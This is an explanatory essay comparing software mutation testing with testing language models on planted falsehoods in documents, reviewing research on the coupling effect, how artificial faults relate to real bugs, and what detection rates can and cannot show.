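# Testing language models with planted falsehoods: what mutation testing teaches about validity

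## How planting faults in programs resembles planting falsehoods in documents

Mutation testing measures how good a set of software tests is. An engineer puts a small fault into a copy of a program and runs the tests to see whether any of them fails. In recent years, researchers have applied the method to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They change a true statement in a scientific paper or financial report into a false one and ask a model to find what is wrong. The false statement is called a planted falsehood, and the tester keeps a record of where it is. A natural error is a false or inconsistent statement that a person or machine wrote without intending it as a test.

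In both fields, it is hard to know what a good score means, because the errors that matter in practice are the ones nobody planted. Software engineers have had the longest time to think about this problem. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces mutation testing to a student paper that Lipton wrote in 1971 and a handful of publications later in that decade. Journals have also tested human reviewers with planted errors. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and according to *The Peer Review Process* no reviewer spotted more than five. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a larger trial, in which 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors.

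### How mutation testing works

Suppose a shop's program grants free delivery when a basket holds more than nine items and the customer is a member. A test consists of an input and the answer the program should give. One test might check that a member with twelve items gets free delivery, and another that a non-member with twelve items pays for it. All the tests together are called the test suite.

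To make a faulty copy, the engineer applies a mutation operator, a rule for changing the program. A common one is "replace *and* with *or*". The resulting copy, called a mutant, grants free delivery when either condition holds. The test with the member still passes, because a member with twelve items gets free delivery under both versions. The test with the non-member fails, and so "kills" the mutant, because the mutant charges that customer nothing. If the suite had contained only the test with the member, the mutant would have survived, and the engineer would have learned which test was missing. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Google that shows programmers the surviving mutants during code review. It had generated almost 15 million mutants in about six years.

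Two rules keep the count honest. The original program must pass every test before the mutants run, as Jia and Harman explain, since a test that fails on everything would kill every mutant and reveal nothing. The other rule concerns mutants that no test could ever kill. If the engineer changes "more than nine items" to "at least ten items", the text of the program is different but its behaviour is the same, because baskets hold whole numbers of items. This is an equivalent mutant, and it would be unfair to hold it against the tests. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), therefore leave equivalent mutants out of the total:

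mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants are hard to subtract because no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. *Sentinel* (2021) notes that engineers usually compute the score as if no mutant were equivalent, which lowers it. Redundant mutants, which tests kill whenever they kill some other mutant, raise it. Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation Testing Advances*, conclude that the resulting number is hard to interpret. So even in software, where a computer determines whether a test failed, a mutation score of 80% does not mean that the tests would catch 80% of any other set of faults.

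### The same roles in a document

In mutation testing, an engineer plants faults in a program to grade its tests rather than the program itself. A planted-falsehood evaluation works the same way, with a document in place of the program and a model in place of the test suite.

| In software | In a document test |
|---|---|
| Original program | Original document |
| Mutation operator | Rule for editing, such as "replace a number with another of the same length" |
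| Mutant | Copy of the document with one planted falsehood |
| Test suite | Model under test, together with its instructions |
| Kill | The model flags the planted falsehood |
| Surviving mutant | A planted falsehood that the model misses |
| Equivalent mutant | An edit that leaves the statement true |
| Mutation score | Detection rate |

This invented company report illustrates the counting: "Halden Tools had revenue of 40 million euros in 2024. In 2025 revenue was 50 million euros, up 25%. Of the 2025 total, the northern branch brought in 20 million and the southern branch 30 million, so the southern branch was the larger." A model reads the original and finds nothing wrong with it. A tester makes five copies, each with one edit, and asks the same model to list any errors.

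| Original words | Edited words | Is the edited statement false? | Does the model flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| up 25% | up 20% | Yes | No |
| up 25% | down 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 50 million euros | 70 million euros | Yes | Yes |
| the southern branch was the larger | the northern branch was the larger | Yes | Yes |
| up 25% | up a quarter | No | No |

The model flags three of the five edited copies, a raw detection rate of 60%. But "up a quarter" is an equivalent mutant, because a quarter is the same as 25%, so the model was right not to flag it. Excluding that copy, the model detects three of four falsehoods, or 75%. The one it misses, "up 20%", closely resembles a natural error, since an accountant might get that figure by dividing the increase of 10 million by the new revenue instead of the old.

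The analogy is imperfect in one way that affects the score. A test suite that passes on the original program can never fail on an equivalent mutant, because the two behave identically, but a model can wrongly flag an edit such as "up a quarter" that leaves the statement true. A careless tester would then count four catches out of five and report 80%, crediting the model for a mistake. Testers can also make such an edit deliberately, as a control. This sham edit is made like a planted falsehood but leaves the statement true, so a model that flags it is reacting to something other than falsity.

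Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, followed the software procedure very closely. They showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a short program with a description of what it should do, and asked whether the two matched. They mutated the program and asked again only if the model had accepted the original pair.

The rule that a model must accept the original is hard to follow with long documents, because the originals usually contain inconsistencies already. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, had financial experts plant one inconsistency in each of several hundred documents, and counted a success if the planted one appeared anywhere in the model's list. The best model, GPT-5, found 64% of them. When they ran GPT-5 on 50 research papers and checked its 196 suggestions by hand,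 they judged 136 to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. The rule would have excluded many of those papers because the model had correctly found inconsistencies in them.

### Grading a reader and grading a grader

Testers use planted falsehoods in two ways. In the Halden example, the model's task is to find errors, and the detection rate measures how well it does so. In other studies, the model grades somebody's work, and the tester wants to know whether the grades can be trusted. The mutant is then a damaged version of the work, and a grader can kill it by naming the defect or by giving it a lower grade than the undamaged version.

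In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) tested automatic graders of class diagrams, which are drawings of the main concepts in a software system and the relations between them. They wrote 11 mutation operators, such as removing a class or adding one from an unrelated field, and produced 547 damaged diagrams. Six graders, made from three models with two sets of instructions each, killed 82.4% of the mutants overall. Human annotators checked the graders' complaints about ten undamaged diagrams. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-codex had almost the same kill rate, 86.6% and 87.1%, but the annotators upheld only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's complaints against 63.7% of GPT-5.3-codex's. The kill rate alone is not enough to judge a grader, because a grader can score well by complaining about everything.

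When a test measures how far a planted defect lowers a grader's mark, a small drop is ambiguous, because the grader may have overlooked the defect or may have seen it and thought it minor. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports a trial in which automatic graders marked each of seven damaged copies of one project three times. The only kind of damage that lowered the mark much was a script that generated random numbers and presented them as official data. The mark barely fell for a broken cross-reference, which is arguably correct, or for a headline finding that contradicted the actual result, which is harder to excuse.

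Planted defects can also help repair a grader. *Mubric* (2026) is a method for writing the marking schemes that such graders follow. The scheme has to give damaged answers sufficiently lower scores than sound ones.

### Why testers plant errors at all

A tester who plants a falsehood knows what is wrong and where. Natural errors are harder to use, as Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *FLAWS*. The note left on a withdrawn paper often does not specify the mistake, and the paper may contain others. One research group that labelled such errors by hand ended up with 91 in 83 papers.

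The next advantage is that planting errors can supply many test cases, although the effort required depends on who does the planting. Lovering and colleagues employed experts, who needed two hours on average to create, annotate and review one inconsistency. Xi and colleagues had two language models write the errors and obtained 713 altered papers. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, wrote programs that generate radiation-dose calculations, each with a correct answer and, on demand, a known mistake. These programs can supply unlimited test cases, but only for problems that a program can generate.

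A tester can also make new items after a model's training has ended, so that the model cannot have read them. Xi and colleagues chose papers first posted after January 2025 for this reason, and *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) draws on more than 900 financial documents from 2025. A model trained later may have read those documents too, but the tester can replace them. Nusrat's test items depend on a secret key, and if they leak, a new key yields a new set. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and then published all the errors, reasoning that anyone could repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

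Finally, planting gives control over the type of error. Nusrat tested one particular slip, the omission of a correction for distance in a radiation-dose calculation, by putting it into 20 worksheets. The three best models in that trial caught it every time, while three weaker ones accepted it in 16 to 18 cases. A collection of natural errors would be unlikely to contain 20 clean examples of the same slip. This control is also a concern, because whoever plants the errors can make a test harder or easier at will. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and the scores spread out, from 30 to 71 out of 100, only after several revisions. Those scores reflect both the models and Litvak's choice of errors.

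### From a detection rate to a claim about the model

Suppose a model scores 75% on the Halden report and on a thousand reports like it. People want to conclude that because the model detects planted falsehoods, it will also detect natural errors. They then want to conclude that a model this good at detecting errors is truthful, meaning that its own assertions are reliable.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) describes the fundamental premise of mutation testing as the idea that artificial faults simulate real ones. In this literature, a real fault is a bug that programmers introduced during development. The premise is supported in part by the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests that detect all simple faults also detect most complex ones. Petrović and colleagues frame the premise as an empirical question of whether tests that detect mutants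 also detect real faults.

Automatic checks on a language model's output can catch most planted errors and still miss many real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines systems that turn a question into a database query and use such checks to hold back doubtful answers. The checks that followed fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kind they covered, and those that relied on a model's judgement stopped 70 to 90%. But the checks stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the system had produced by itself. They also held back between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers, so they stopped real errors not much more often than they stopped correct answers.

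The second step is a larger inference, because finding a mistake in someone else's text is a different task from avoiding it in one's own. In Nusrat's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 applied the distance correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When it saw only a colleague's final result, it accepted 6 of 20 results that were wrong because the colleague had omitted the correction.

Both steps are harder to judge because a model differs from a test suite in several respects. A well-made software test gives the same result every time, but a language model may flag "up 20%" in one run and pass it in the next. Testers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero, but *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cautions that even this does not guarantee the same output twice. Testers therefore often repeat runs. *Mubric*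 rescores doubtful cases three times and takes the majority result. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors in the extra runs, which suggests that the models consistently miss some errors.

A model also has knowledge from training on a large part of the internet, whereas the shop's test suite contains only what the engineer wrote into it. If Halden Tools were a real company and its report were in the training data, the model could flag "70 million" from memory, without adding up the two branches. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it would find errors in an unpublished report.

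A model can also detect that it is being tested, because a prompt that asks for errors suggests there may be some, and the edit itself can leave traces. Nusrat calculated that a checker that did no arithmetic could catch 37% of the planted errors while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct calculations.

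## The coupling effect: why simple faults might stand in for complex ones

Mutants usually contain one small change, but real bugs can spread over several lines or files, and nobody could plant every possible combination of faults. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) gave two reasons to think that small faults are enough.

The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". If so, the faults worth testing for are small departures from the correct program. The second is the coupling effect. In their definition, as quoted in a textbook in O'Reilly's online library, test data that detects every program with only a simple error is "so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors". In the summary of their 1978 paper, they claim only that this happens "in many cases".

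Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, showed how the coupling effect fits together with the assumption that programmers are competent. If the programmer is competent, either the program is correct or one of its neighbours, the programs close to it, is. The tester looks for test data on which the program gives only right answers, while every neighbour that behaves differently gives a different answer at least once. Such data rules out those neighbours, so the program must be correct. There are too many neighbours to run, so the tester runs only the mutants, a small group very close to the program. The coupling effect is the claim that test data that kills the mutants also kills the other neighbours.

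Budd and colleagues proved the claim for decision tables, simple programs that list combinations of yes/no conditions and the actions to take for each. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has about a million possible inputs, but ruling out every other table with the same conditions and actions takes at most 400 tests. The proof requires each rule to lead to a different set of actions. They found a counterexample with four conditions when rules can share the same actions. One program's answer depends on whether conditions 1 and 3 match, and the other's on whether conditions 2 and 4 match. Eight inputs kill every mutant of the first program. But in all eight, either both pairs match or both pairs differ, so the second program passes every test, even though the two programs disagree on the input "no, no, yes, no". The second program follows a different rule, rather than the first program's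 rule with a slip in it, and happens to give the same answers on these eight inputs.

### How close to correct are real programs?

Programmers keep a record of their changes, so researchers can measure how much a faulty program differed from its repaired version. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, describe an early count of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX, of which 21% involved a single token, the smallest unit of program text, such as a name, a number or a plus sign.

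For their own study, they sampled a total of 240,000 sets of changes from more than 5,000 open-source projects in four programming languages. A typical change involved three to four tokens. Among the changes in bug fixes, only 19 to 35% averaged one token or less, depending on the language, and about four-fifths averaged five tokens or less. Swapping one operator for another, as in the delivery program, accounted for less than 1% of the changes in fixes that touched only one place.

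These figures are approximate because the classifier that separated bug fixes from other changes was right about 79% of the time. In a smaller, hand-classified set, the average was higher, between 6.5 and 10.7 tokens. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) objects that counting tokens can exaggerate the distance, because one mutation can alter several tokens and programmers often include unrelated changes in a fix.

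Stein and colleagues therefore measured distance in mutations. They took 397 confirmed bugs from five Java projects, involving changes to 471 files. For each file, they started with the repaired version and searched for a chain of mutations that would turn it back into the faulty one. With the 11 default operators of Pitest, a widely used mutation tool, they recreated 14 of the 471 changes exactly, each with a single mutation, and made no progress on 320. They then added five operators, including one that could replace any name with another. With the larger set, they recreated 27 changes exactly and made no progress on 97.

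The main obstacle was that many faulty versions contained a call to another part of the program, while the repaired versions did not. A general rule would have to choose the right call and where to put it from practically unlimited possibilities.

Despite these results, Stein and colleagues believe that the hypothesis holds. Most of their partial recreations covered at least half of the required changes, so they doubled the number of mutations in those recreations to estimate how many a full one would need. They estimate that 10 or fewer mutations would recreate 60% of the bugs, and 20 or fewer would recreate 80%. The estimate leaves out the bugs on which they made no progress and assumes that the missing half would be as simple as the half they found. They also concede that the same data would count strongly against the hypothesis on the stricter reading of Gopinath and colleagues, which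 requires a single mutation to be enough. Researchers have never agreed on how close "close to being correct" is. Both studies found that single mutations seldom look like real bugs, so the case for mutation testing depends heavily on the coupling effect.

### Two faults at once

Researchers usually test the coupling effect by building a test suite that kills every mutant with one fault, then running it on mutants with two or more. In the 1978 experiments in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, the tests killed all of the more than 22,000 mutants with several faults. Jeff Offutt ran larger experiments, published in 1989 and 1992. *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs* (Bybro, 2003) gives the results for one small program from the 1992 paper. A suite that killed all 951 of the program's single mutants missed only ten of its 350,982 double mutants.

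Offutt distinguished the mutation coupling effect, in which the simple and complex faults are both mutants, from the general coupling effect, which concerns faults of any kind. The double-mutant experiments support only the first, because two mutations in the same program may not resemble a complex bug a programmer would write.

A test suite can miss a double mutant because of fault masking, in which one fault hides the effect of another. Suppose members of the shop get 10% off, and delivery costs 5 euros for a small basket. A member with a 50-euro basket should pay 50 − 5 + 5 = 50 euros. If the program omits the discount, it charges 55 euros, and if it omits the delivery fee, it charges 45. A test with this basket detects either fault alone. But if the program omits both, it charges 50 euros, and the test passes. An 80-euro basket would expose the faults, because the correct price is 77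 euros and the program charges 80.

In a series of papers from 1995 to 2003, Wah calculated how often such coincidences should happen. Wah modeled a program as a chain of functions, each passing its result to the next. All the functions have the same number of possible inputs and outputs, *n*, and a fault is equally likely to replace a function with any other. If one test detects each of two faults separately, the chance that it misses them together is about 1/*n*. With two such tests, the chance that both miss them is about 1/*n*².

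Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017), in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, relaxed some of these assumptions. Their argument can be followed in the delivery example. The first fault passes 50 euros to the delivery step instead of 45. A faulty delivery step masks this error only if it turns 50 into the correct final price. If the step has *n* possible outputs and all are equally likely, this happens once in *n* cases. The probability that a test that detects a fault alone will still detect it alongside a second fault is therefore:

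κ = 1 − 1/n

If the price can be any amount from 0 to 99.99 euros, *n* is 10,000 and masking is very rare. If the only outputs are "free delivery" and "no free delivery", *n* is 2 and the formula gives a one-half chance of masking. Actual faults in yes/no rules can mask each other much less often than that. For expressions with a restricted set of logical operators, Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) proved that tests which detect certain kinds of fault separately also detect them in combination.

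The formula assumes that all faulty versions are equally likely, which is unrealistic. As Gopinath and colleagues point out, a bug in a sorting function is unlikely to turn it into one that shuffles. They expect masking to be rare among realistic faults too, but could not derive this from the theory.

The formula also works only for faults that can be separated into different steps. Their counterexample is a function that swaps two values, returning (y, x) when given (x, y). Changing the first output gives (x, x), and changing the second gives (y, y). Making both changes gives (x, y), so the function returns its input unchanged. Neither change does this alone, so the pair has to count as a new fault. The theory gives no estimate of how likely a test suite is to catch such faults.

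Gopinath and colleagues then measured masking in 25 open-source Java projects. They took changes from each project's history, reversed them one at a time in the latest version, and kept the reversals that made at least one test fail. They combined these at random into 1,126 pairs. Of the tests that failed on either fault alone, about 99.9% also failed when both faults were present. In one large mathematics library they combined up to 64 faults, and the figure was still 99.0%. One exception was the beanutils project, where an average of 4.8 tests failed on the separate faults and only 1.6 on the pairs. Combinations can also make new tests fail, and *Debugging the Undebuggable* (2025) includes both this effect and masking in a formal model of how faults interact.

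This is good evidence that unrelated faults seldom hide one another. But two changes chosen at random from a large library are probably unrelated, whereas the parts of a complex bug may all come from one misunderstanding. Gopinath and colleagues had raised a similar worry about double mutants in 2014. Tests might catch 90% or more of all complex faults and still miss most of those programmers actually make. Only a direct comparison with real faults can settle this. Petrović and colleagues found that mutants were coupled to serious past faults at Google, and Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, found the same for 71 of 100 recent security vulnerabilities.

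### Does the argument carry over to text?

The studies above concern programs, so the analysis below is original and uses invented examples. If the coupling effect held for documents, a model that detects single planted falsehoods would also detect most passages that are false in more complicated ways.

This is plausible for passages with several unrelated errors, which are easier to recognise as false than passages with one. Suppose a clerk copies out the Halden Tools report and makes three unrelated slips, each of which contradicts something else in the report. If a model has an independent 75% chance of detecting each slip, it will miss all three only once in 64 cases.

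The result differs when the changes are related. The original report gave revenue of 40 million euros in 2024 and 50 million in 2025, an increase of 25%. Of the 2025 revenue, 20 million came from the northern branch and 30 million from the southern. The next table shows the figures changed one after another, with each earlier change kept.

| Change | Remaining contradictions |
|---|---|
| 2025 revenue becomes 70 million | A rise from 40 to 70 million is 75%, not 25%; the branches add up to only 50 million |
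| The increase becomes 75% | The branches add up to only 50 million |
| The southern branch's revenue becomes 50 million | None |

The final version has three false figures instead of one, yet nobody could find any of them by checking the report against itself. Each change would have caused a contradiction if the tester had made it alone. A model could therefore detect each single edit and still accept the passage that combines them.

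Random edits would rarely be this consistent with each other. A whole percentage picked at random between 1 and 100 would match the new revenue once in 100 tries, a coincidence much like those Wah calculated. But authors do not pick their figures at random. If an accountant types 50 million for the southern branch by mistake, the spreadsheet calculates total revenue of 70 million and an increase of 75%. That one mistake produces the consistent false report, and we can learn little about whether a model would catch it from a detection rate measured on isolated edits.

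Fault masking is less of a problem in software, because the tester can try another basket, whereas a reader of the false Halden report has to look outside it, perhaps at the company's bank statements or tax return. A model that can search for such documents, or that remembers the real figures, might still find the error. A falsehood is also harder to keep consistent in a long document. A full annual report may use the revenue figure in the tax calculation, the cash flow statement and the chairman's letter, and anyone who falsifies the figure has to adjust all of them. Single edits are therefore probably a better guide to how a model handles long, closely connected documents than to how it handles short ones.

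Other misleading passages contain no false statements. Suppose half of the southern branch's revenue came from one order that will never be repeated, and the report does not mention it. A tester could create this omission by deleting a sentence. Deletion is also a common mutation in software, where a test may fail because the program no longer does something it should. But the sentences left in the report are all true, and a reader will notice the omission only if they know what should be there. A selection of facts can mislead in the same way. Revenue rose by 25% in 2025, but if it had been 60 million in 2023, it was still lower than two years earlier. A test made entirely of false statements cannot measure whether a model notices either problem.

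A falsehood that most sources repeat is difficult for a different reason. Suppose newspapers have always written that Halden Tools was founded in 1921, but the correct year is 1931. If a tester changes 1931 to 1921 in an accurate document, the edited version matches nearly everything about the company in a model's training data. The model may accept the planted falsehood and flag the original. Its success at detecting errors in less familiar facts would not show whether it had learned this mistake.

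### What would replace the competent programmer?

The competent programmer hypothesis is about programmers, so its counterpart for documents depends on who wrote the text. Honest, careful authors are the closest match to competent programmers. Nearly everything they write is true, and some of their errors are single wrong digits. But they can also misunderstand something and build on the misunderstanding. Because they check that their figures agree, the errors that survive may be the ones consistent with the rest of the text.

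Careless authors make more errors and check less, so they leave more contradictions. Single edits probably imitate their mistakes best. Lovering and colleagues confirmed 136 inconsistencies in published research papers, which shows that such errors are common, although a search for inconsistencies could not have found errors that are consistent with the rest of the paper.

The hypothesis has to change more for liars. A false report may differ from the true one by only a few words, but the liar chooses those words and has a reason to alter anything that would expose the lie. The corresponding assumption would be that competent liars write documents that are nearly consistent.

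Language models can make the same kinds of errors as all of these authors. A model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If it writes 70 million early on, it may later use that figure to calculate an increase of 75%, as the spreadsheet did. It may also contradict itself several pages later, like a careless author, or repeat a common falsehood from its training data.

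A tester could try to learn realistic edits for each kind of author from examples. Stein and colleagues suggest doing this for software, using past bugs to create mutation operators for a particular program. For documents, the examples might come from published corrections and restated accounts. But Görz and colleagues warn that mutants modelled on past fixes favour tests that find familiar kinds of fault. This bias could be worse for documents, because people publish corrections only for errors someone has noticed, and consistent falsehoods are especially hard to notice.

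## What experiments on software found about artificial and real faults

Experiments with double mutants compare artificial faults with other artificial faults. Since the 1990s, researchers have also compared mutants with bugs that programmers made by accident, to see whether mutants are realistic. "Realistic" can mean that a mutant looks like a real bug, that the same tests detect both, or that test suites with higher mutation scores find more real bugs. Any of these can be true without the others.

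In the delivery program, members get free delivery when their basket holds more than nine items. Suppose the programmer who wrote the item counter forgot that the shop adds a free sample to some baskets. When a member buys nine items and gets a sample, the program counts ten items and doesn't charge for delivery. A mutant of the correct program might instead replace "more than nine" with "at least nine". The bug and the mutant are in different parts of the program and look different, but a test with nine purchased items and a free sample detects both, because the member should pay for delivery and neither faulty version charges for it.

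Single mutations seldom look like real bugs, so the case for using mutants depends on how they behave. Researchers say that a real bug is coupled to a mutant when the same tests detect both. Even if most bugs are coupled to some mutant, the mutation score may be a poor guide to how many bugs a test suite finds, because many mutants may not be coupled to any bug.

### Do the same tests detect mutants and real bugs?

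The earliest comparison, by Daran and Thévenod-Fosse in 1996, covered 12 faults in one program of 1,000 lines. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) searched the histories of five open-source Java programs and found 1,179 changes that developers had labelled as bug fixes. They kept a bug only if a test could reproduce it and they could separate its fix from unrelated changes, which left 357 bugs.

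For each bug, the researchers had one test suite that missed it and another that caught it because a single test had been added or strengthened. They made mutants of the repaired program and checked whether that test killed any that the first suite had missed. It did for 262 of the 357 bugs, or 73%.

Coverage, the measure of which lines of a program its tests run, explains some of this success. Many of the new tests ran lines that no earlier test had run, and such tests usually kill some of the mutants there. Of the tests that reached new lines, 94% killed at least one additional mutant, and the average was 28. Of the tests that reached none, only 59% did, and the average was two. Engineers can already measure coverage easily, so the 59% is a better indication of what mutants add.

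Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled bugs by hand. For 25 of them, a more thorough version of an existing mutation operator would have been enough, and 7 needed a new operator. For the other 63, more than one in six of all the bugs, they could think of no suitable operator. In 37 of these cases, the programmer had used an incorrect algorithm, which developers had to modify or rewrite. In another, the program called a function that returned a percentage when it needed the cumulative percentage. The mistake in these bugs was in the choice of method rather than in how the program carried it out.

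Petrović and colleagues obtained a similar figure at Google. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed in the previous six months and mutated the lines that each fix had changed. They looked for mutants that survived the tests from before the fix but were detected by the tests that came with the fix. They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 bugs, about 70%. The existing tests already ran the code, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the problem. Half of the fixes affected more than 46 lines, so most of these bugs probably looked very different from a mutant.

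The figure may be somewhat too high. Petrović and colleagues did not filter the fixes by size, and a long fix yields many mutants, any one of which can match. The experiment used almost 400,000 mutants, including every one they could generate for each line, whereas Google's programmers see at most one per line. Petrović and colleagues argue that this makes little difference because most mutants on the same line survive or die together.

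They also inspected 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs and found that 23 had no obvious operator. They conclude that mutation testing helps to assess whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they have chosen the right one. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a method that might reach bugs of that kind by altering a program's stated purpose to produce a similar but different implementation.

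*Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults with Defects4J 2.0* (Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque, 2022) confirmed that the coupling effect mostly holds and that capturing all bugs would require more mutation operators. Defects4J is a public collection of real Java bugs. It grew out of the 357 that Just and colleagues had gathered, so their results and the 2022 results partly rest on the same bugs. Stein and colleagues put version 2.0 at 835 bugs from 17 projects.

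These studies share two limitations. They include only bugs that somebody noticed, fixed and could reproduce with a test, and bugs that nobody has noticed may be less closely coupled to mutants. The studies also start from a test that reveals a bug and show that it kills mutants, whereas an engineer starts by writing a test to kill a surviving mutant and hopes that it will also reveal an unknown bug.

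In the delivery program, the obvious way to kill the "at least nine" mutant is to test a basket of nine items. This test misses the bug in the item counter unless the basket also contains a free sample. The figures of 73% and 70% are therefore shares of bugs that a mutant could have led someone to find, and engineers would probably have found a smaller share.

### Does a higher mutation score predict finding more real bugs?

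Andrews, Briand and Labiche compared artificial faults with real ones in 2005. Only one of their eight programs, Space, contained real faults. It had 5,905 lines and 38 known faults. According to Just and colleagues, who review the experiment, automatically generated test suites detected about the same share of mutants as of real faults. Andrews and colleagues also studied faults that people had planted by hand, and these seemed harder to detect than real ones. Document tests in which experts wrote the errors, such as that of Lovering and colleagues, may have the same problem, because people who set out to plant an error may choose a subtler one than authors usually make.

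In 2011, Namin and Kakarla repeated the experiment on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the mutation score and the detection of real faults. The correlation was considerably stronger in five small Java classes, but graduate students had planted those faults. Both teams used only a tenth of the possible mutants, and 38 faults in one program were too few to settle the disagreement.

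Just and colleagues had enough bugs for a better test. They used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites, and for 194 of their bugs, some suites caught the bug and others missed it. They compared the mutation scores of suites that caught a bug with those of suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both ran. The suites that caught the bug had significantly higher scores for 182 of the 194 bugs, but the scores still overlapped a good deal. A randomly chosen suite that caught the bug has a higher mutation score than one that missed it about 66 to 81% of the time, depending on the program, compared with 50% by chance.

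This comparison held coverage constant, but not the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues found in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018) that the correlation becomes weak among suites of the same size. The following invented figures show how size can produce a correlation.

| Suite | Number of tests | Mutation score | Real bugs found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
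| A | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| B | 10 | 40% | 2 |
| C | 10 | 50% | 3 |
| D | 100 | 70% | 7 |
| E | 100 | 80% | 6 |
| F | 100 | 90% | 7 |

Across all six suites, the correlation between the mutation score and the number of bugs found is 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. The correlation is zero among the three small suites and also among the three large ones. The whole correlation arises because larger suites kill more mutants and find more bugs. An engineer choosing between A and F could use the mutation score, but counting the tests would work just as well. Choosing the suite with the higher score would not help between D and F, because both find seven bugs.

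Making a test suite larger helps when the additional tests check something new. JCrasher, one of the tools that Just and colleagues used, generated almost 48,000 tests per suite on average, but only 0.6% of its suites caught the bug because the tool checks only for crashes.

Papadakis and colleagues also found that, among suites of the same size, those with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more faults than suites chosen at random. This can happen even when mutation scores and fault detection are only weakly correlated. Suppose the quarter of suites with the highest scores catch a certain bug 40% of the time, and the rest catch it 25% of the time. The correlation between being in the top quarter and catching the bug is only 0.14, but a suite from the top quarter is 1.6 times as likely to catch the bug as one from the rest. Mutants can therefore be a useful guide for improving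 tests even when the mutation score is a poor predictor of whether a particular suite will catch a fault.

The same problem arises with language models. Suppose A, B and C are small models, D, E and F are large ones, and the last two columns show how many planted falsehoods and natural errors each model detects. Larger models tend to be better at most tasks, so they would probably detect more of both. The correlation could again be 0.90, even if, among models of equal general ability, those that detected more planted falsehoods were no better at detecting natural errors. A test of general knowledge might predict how many natural errors each model detects equally well. To find out what planted falsehoods add, testers have to compare models of similar general ability.

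### Does it help if mutants look more like real bugs?

Tool builders have tried to improve mutants by making them resemble real bugs. Ojdanic and colleagues note in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* that researchers had little evidence that faults which look alike also behave alike. They tested this and found that similarity in the program text is a poor guide to similarity in behaviour.

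One reason may be that the form of a change reveals little about whether it is a fault. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign is a common mutation, but it could equally fix a bug. In *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023), Kim, Park and Yoo collected 3,000 bug fixes from C projects, reversed each one to obtain a fault, and grouped all 6,000 changes by form. With the broadest grouping, 70% of the groups contained both fixes and faults. Only 7% did with the narrowest grouping, but two-thirds of the groups in it had a single change and so could not contain both.

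Kim and colleagues then ran TBar, a bug-repair tool, on correct programs. Its changes produced 14% more couplings with real bugs than Pitest's mutants did, and 3% more than those of Major, the tool Just and colleagues had used. By this measure, changes modelled on repairs worked at least as well as conventional mutations.

A mutant's position may matter more than its appearance. *IBIR* (2020) presents a tool that injects faults based on bug reports. With 100 injected faults per bug, the best one had a behavioural similarity to the real bug above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than half of the bugs. Ordinary mutants scored significantly lower. But a bug report contains clues about where the bug is, and a fault in the right place will affect many of the same tests even if it looks different.

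The number of mutants also affects such comparisons. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* reports that the IBIR tool revealed about 90% of the real faults and Pitest about 73%. But IBIR made roughly twice as many mutants as Pitest, and every additional mutant is another chance to match a bug. μBERT, which uses a small language model, revealed about 74% with less than a third as many mutants as Pitest.

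### Mutants written by language models

Large language models can write mutants that no simple rule would produce. In one program, a model replaced the name "rightBlock" with "leftBlock". *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared such mutants with those from older tools on 851 real bugs. The paper's January 2026 version covers more than 701,400 mutants.

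Wang and colleagues tried their own prompt, LLMut, with seven language models. They also ran two existing methods, BugFarm and LLMorpheus, which use different prompts. They counted a bug as detected if the tests that reveal it killed at least one mutant, even if other tests killed that mutant too. The coupling rate is the share of mutants that fail at least one of the tests that reveal the bug.

They also measured how closely the failing tests for a mutant matched those for the bug:

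overlap = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)

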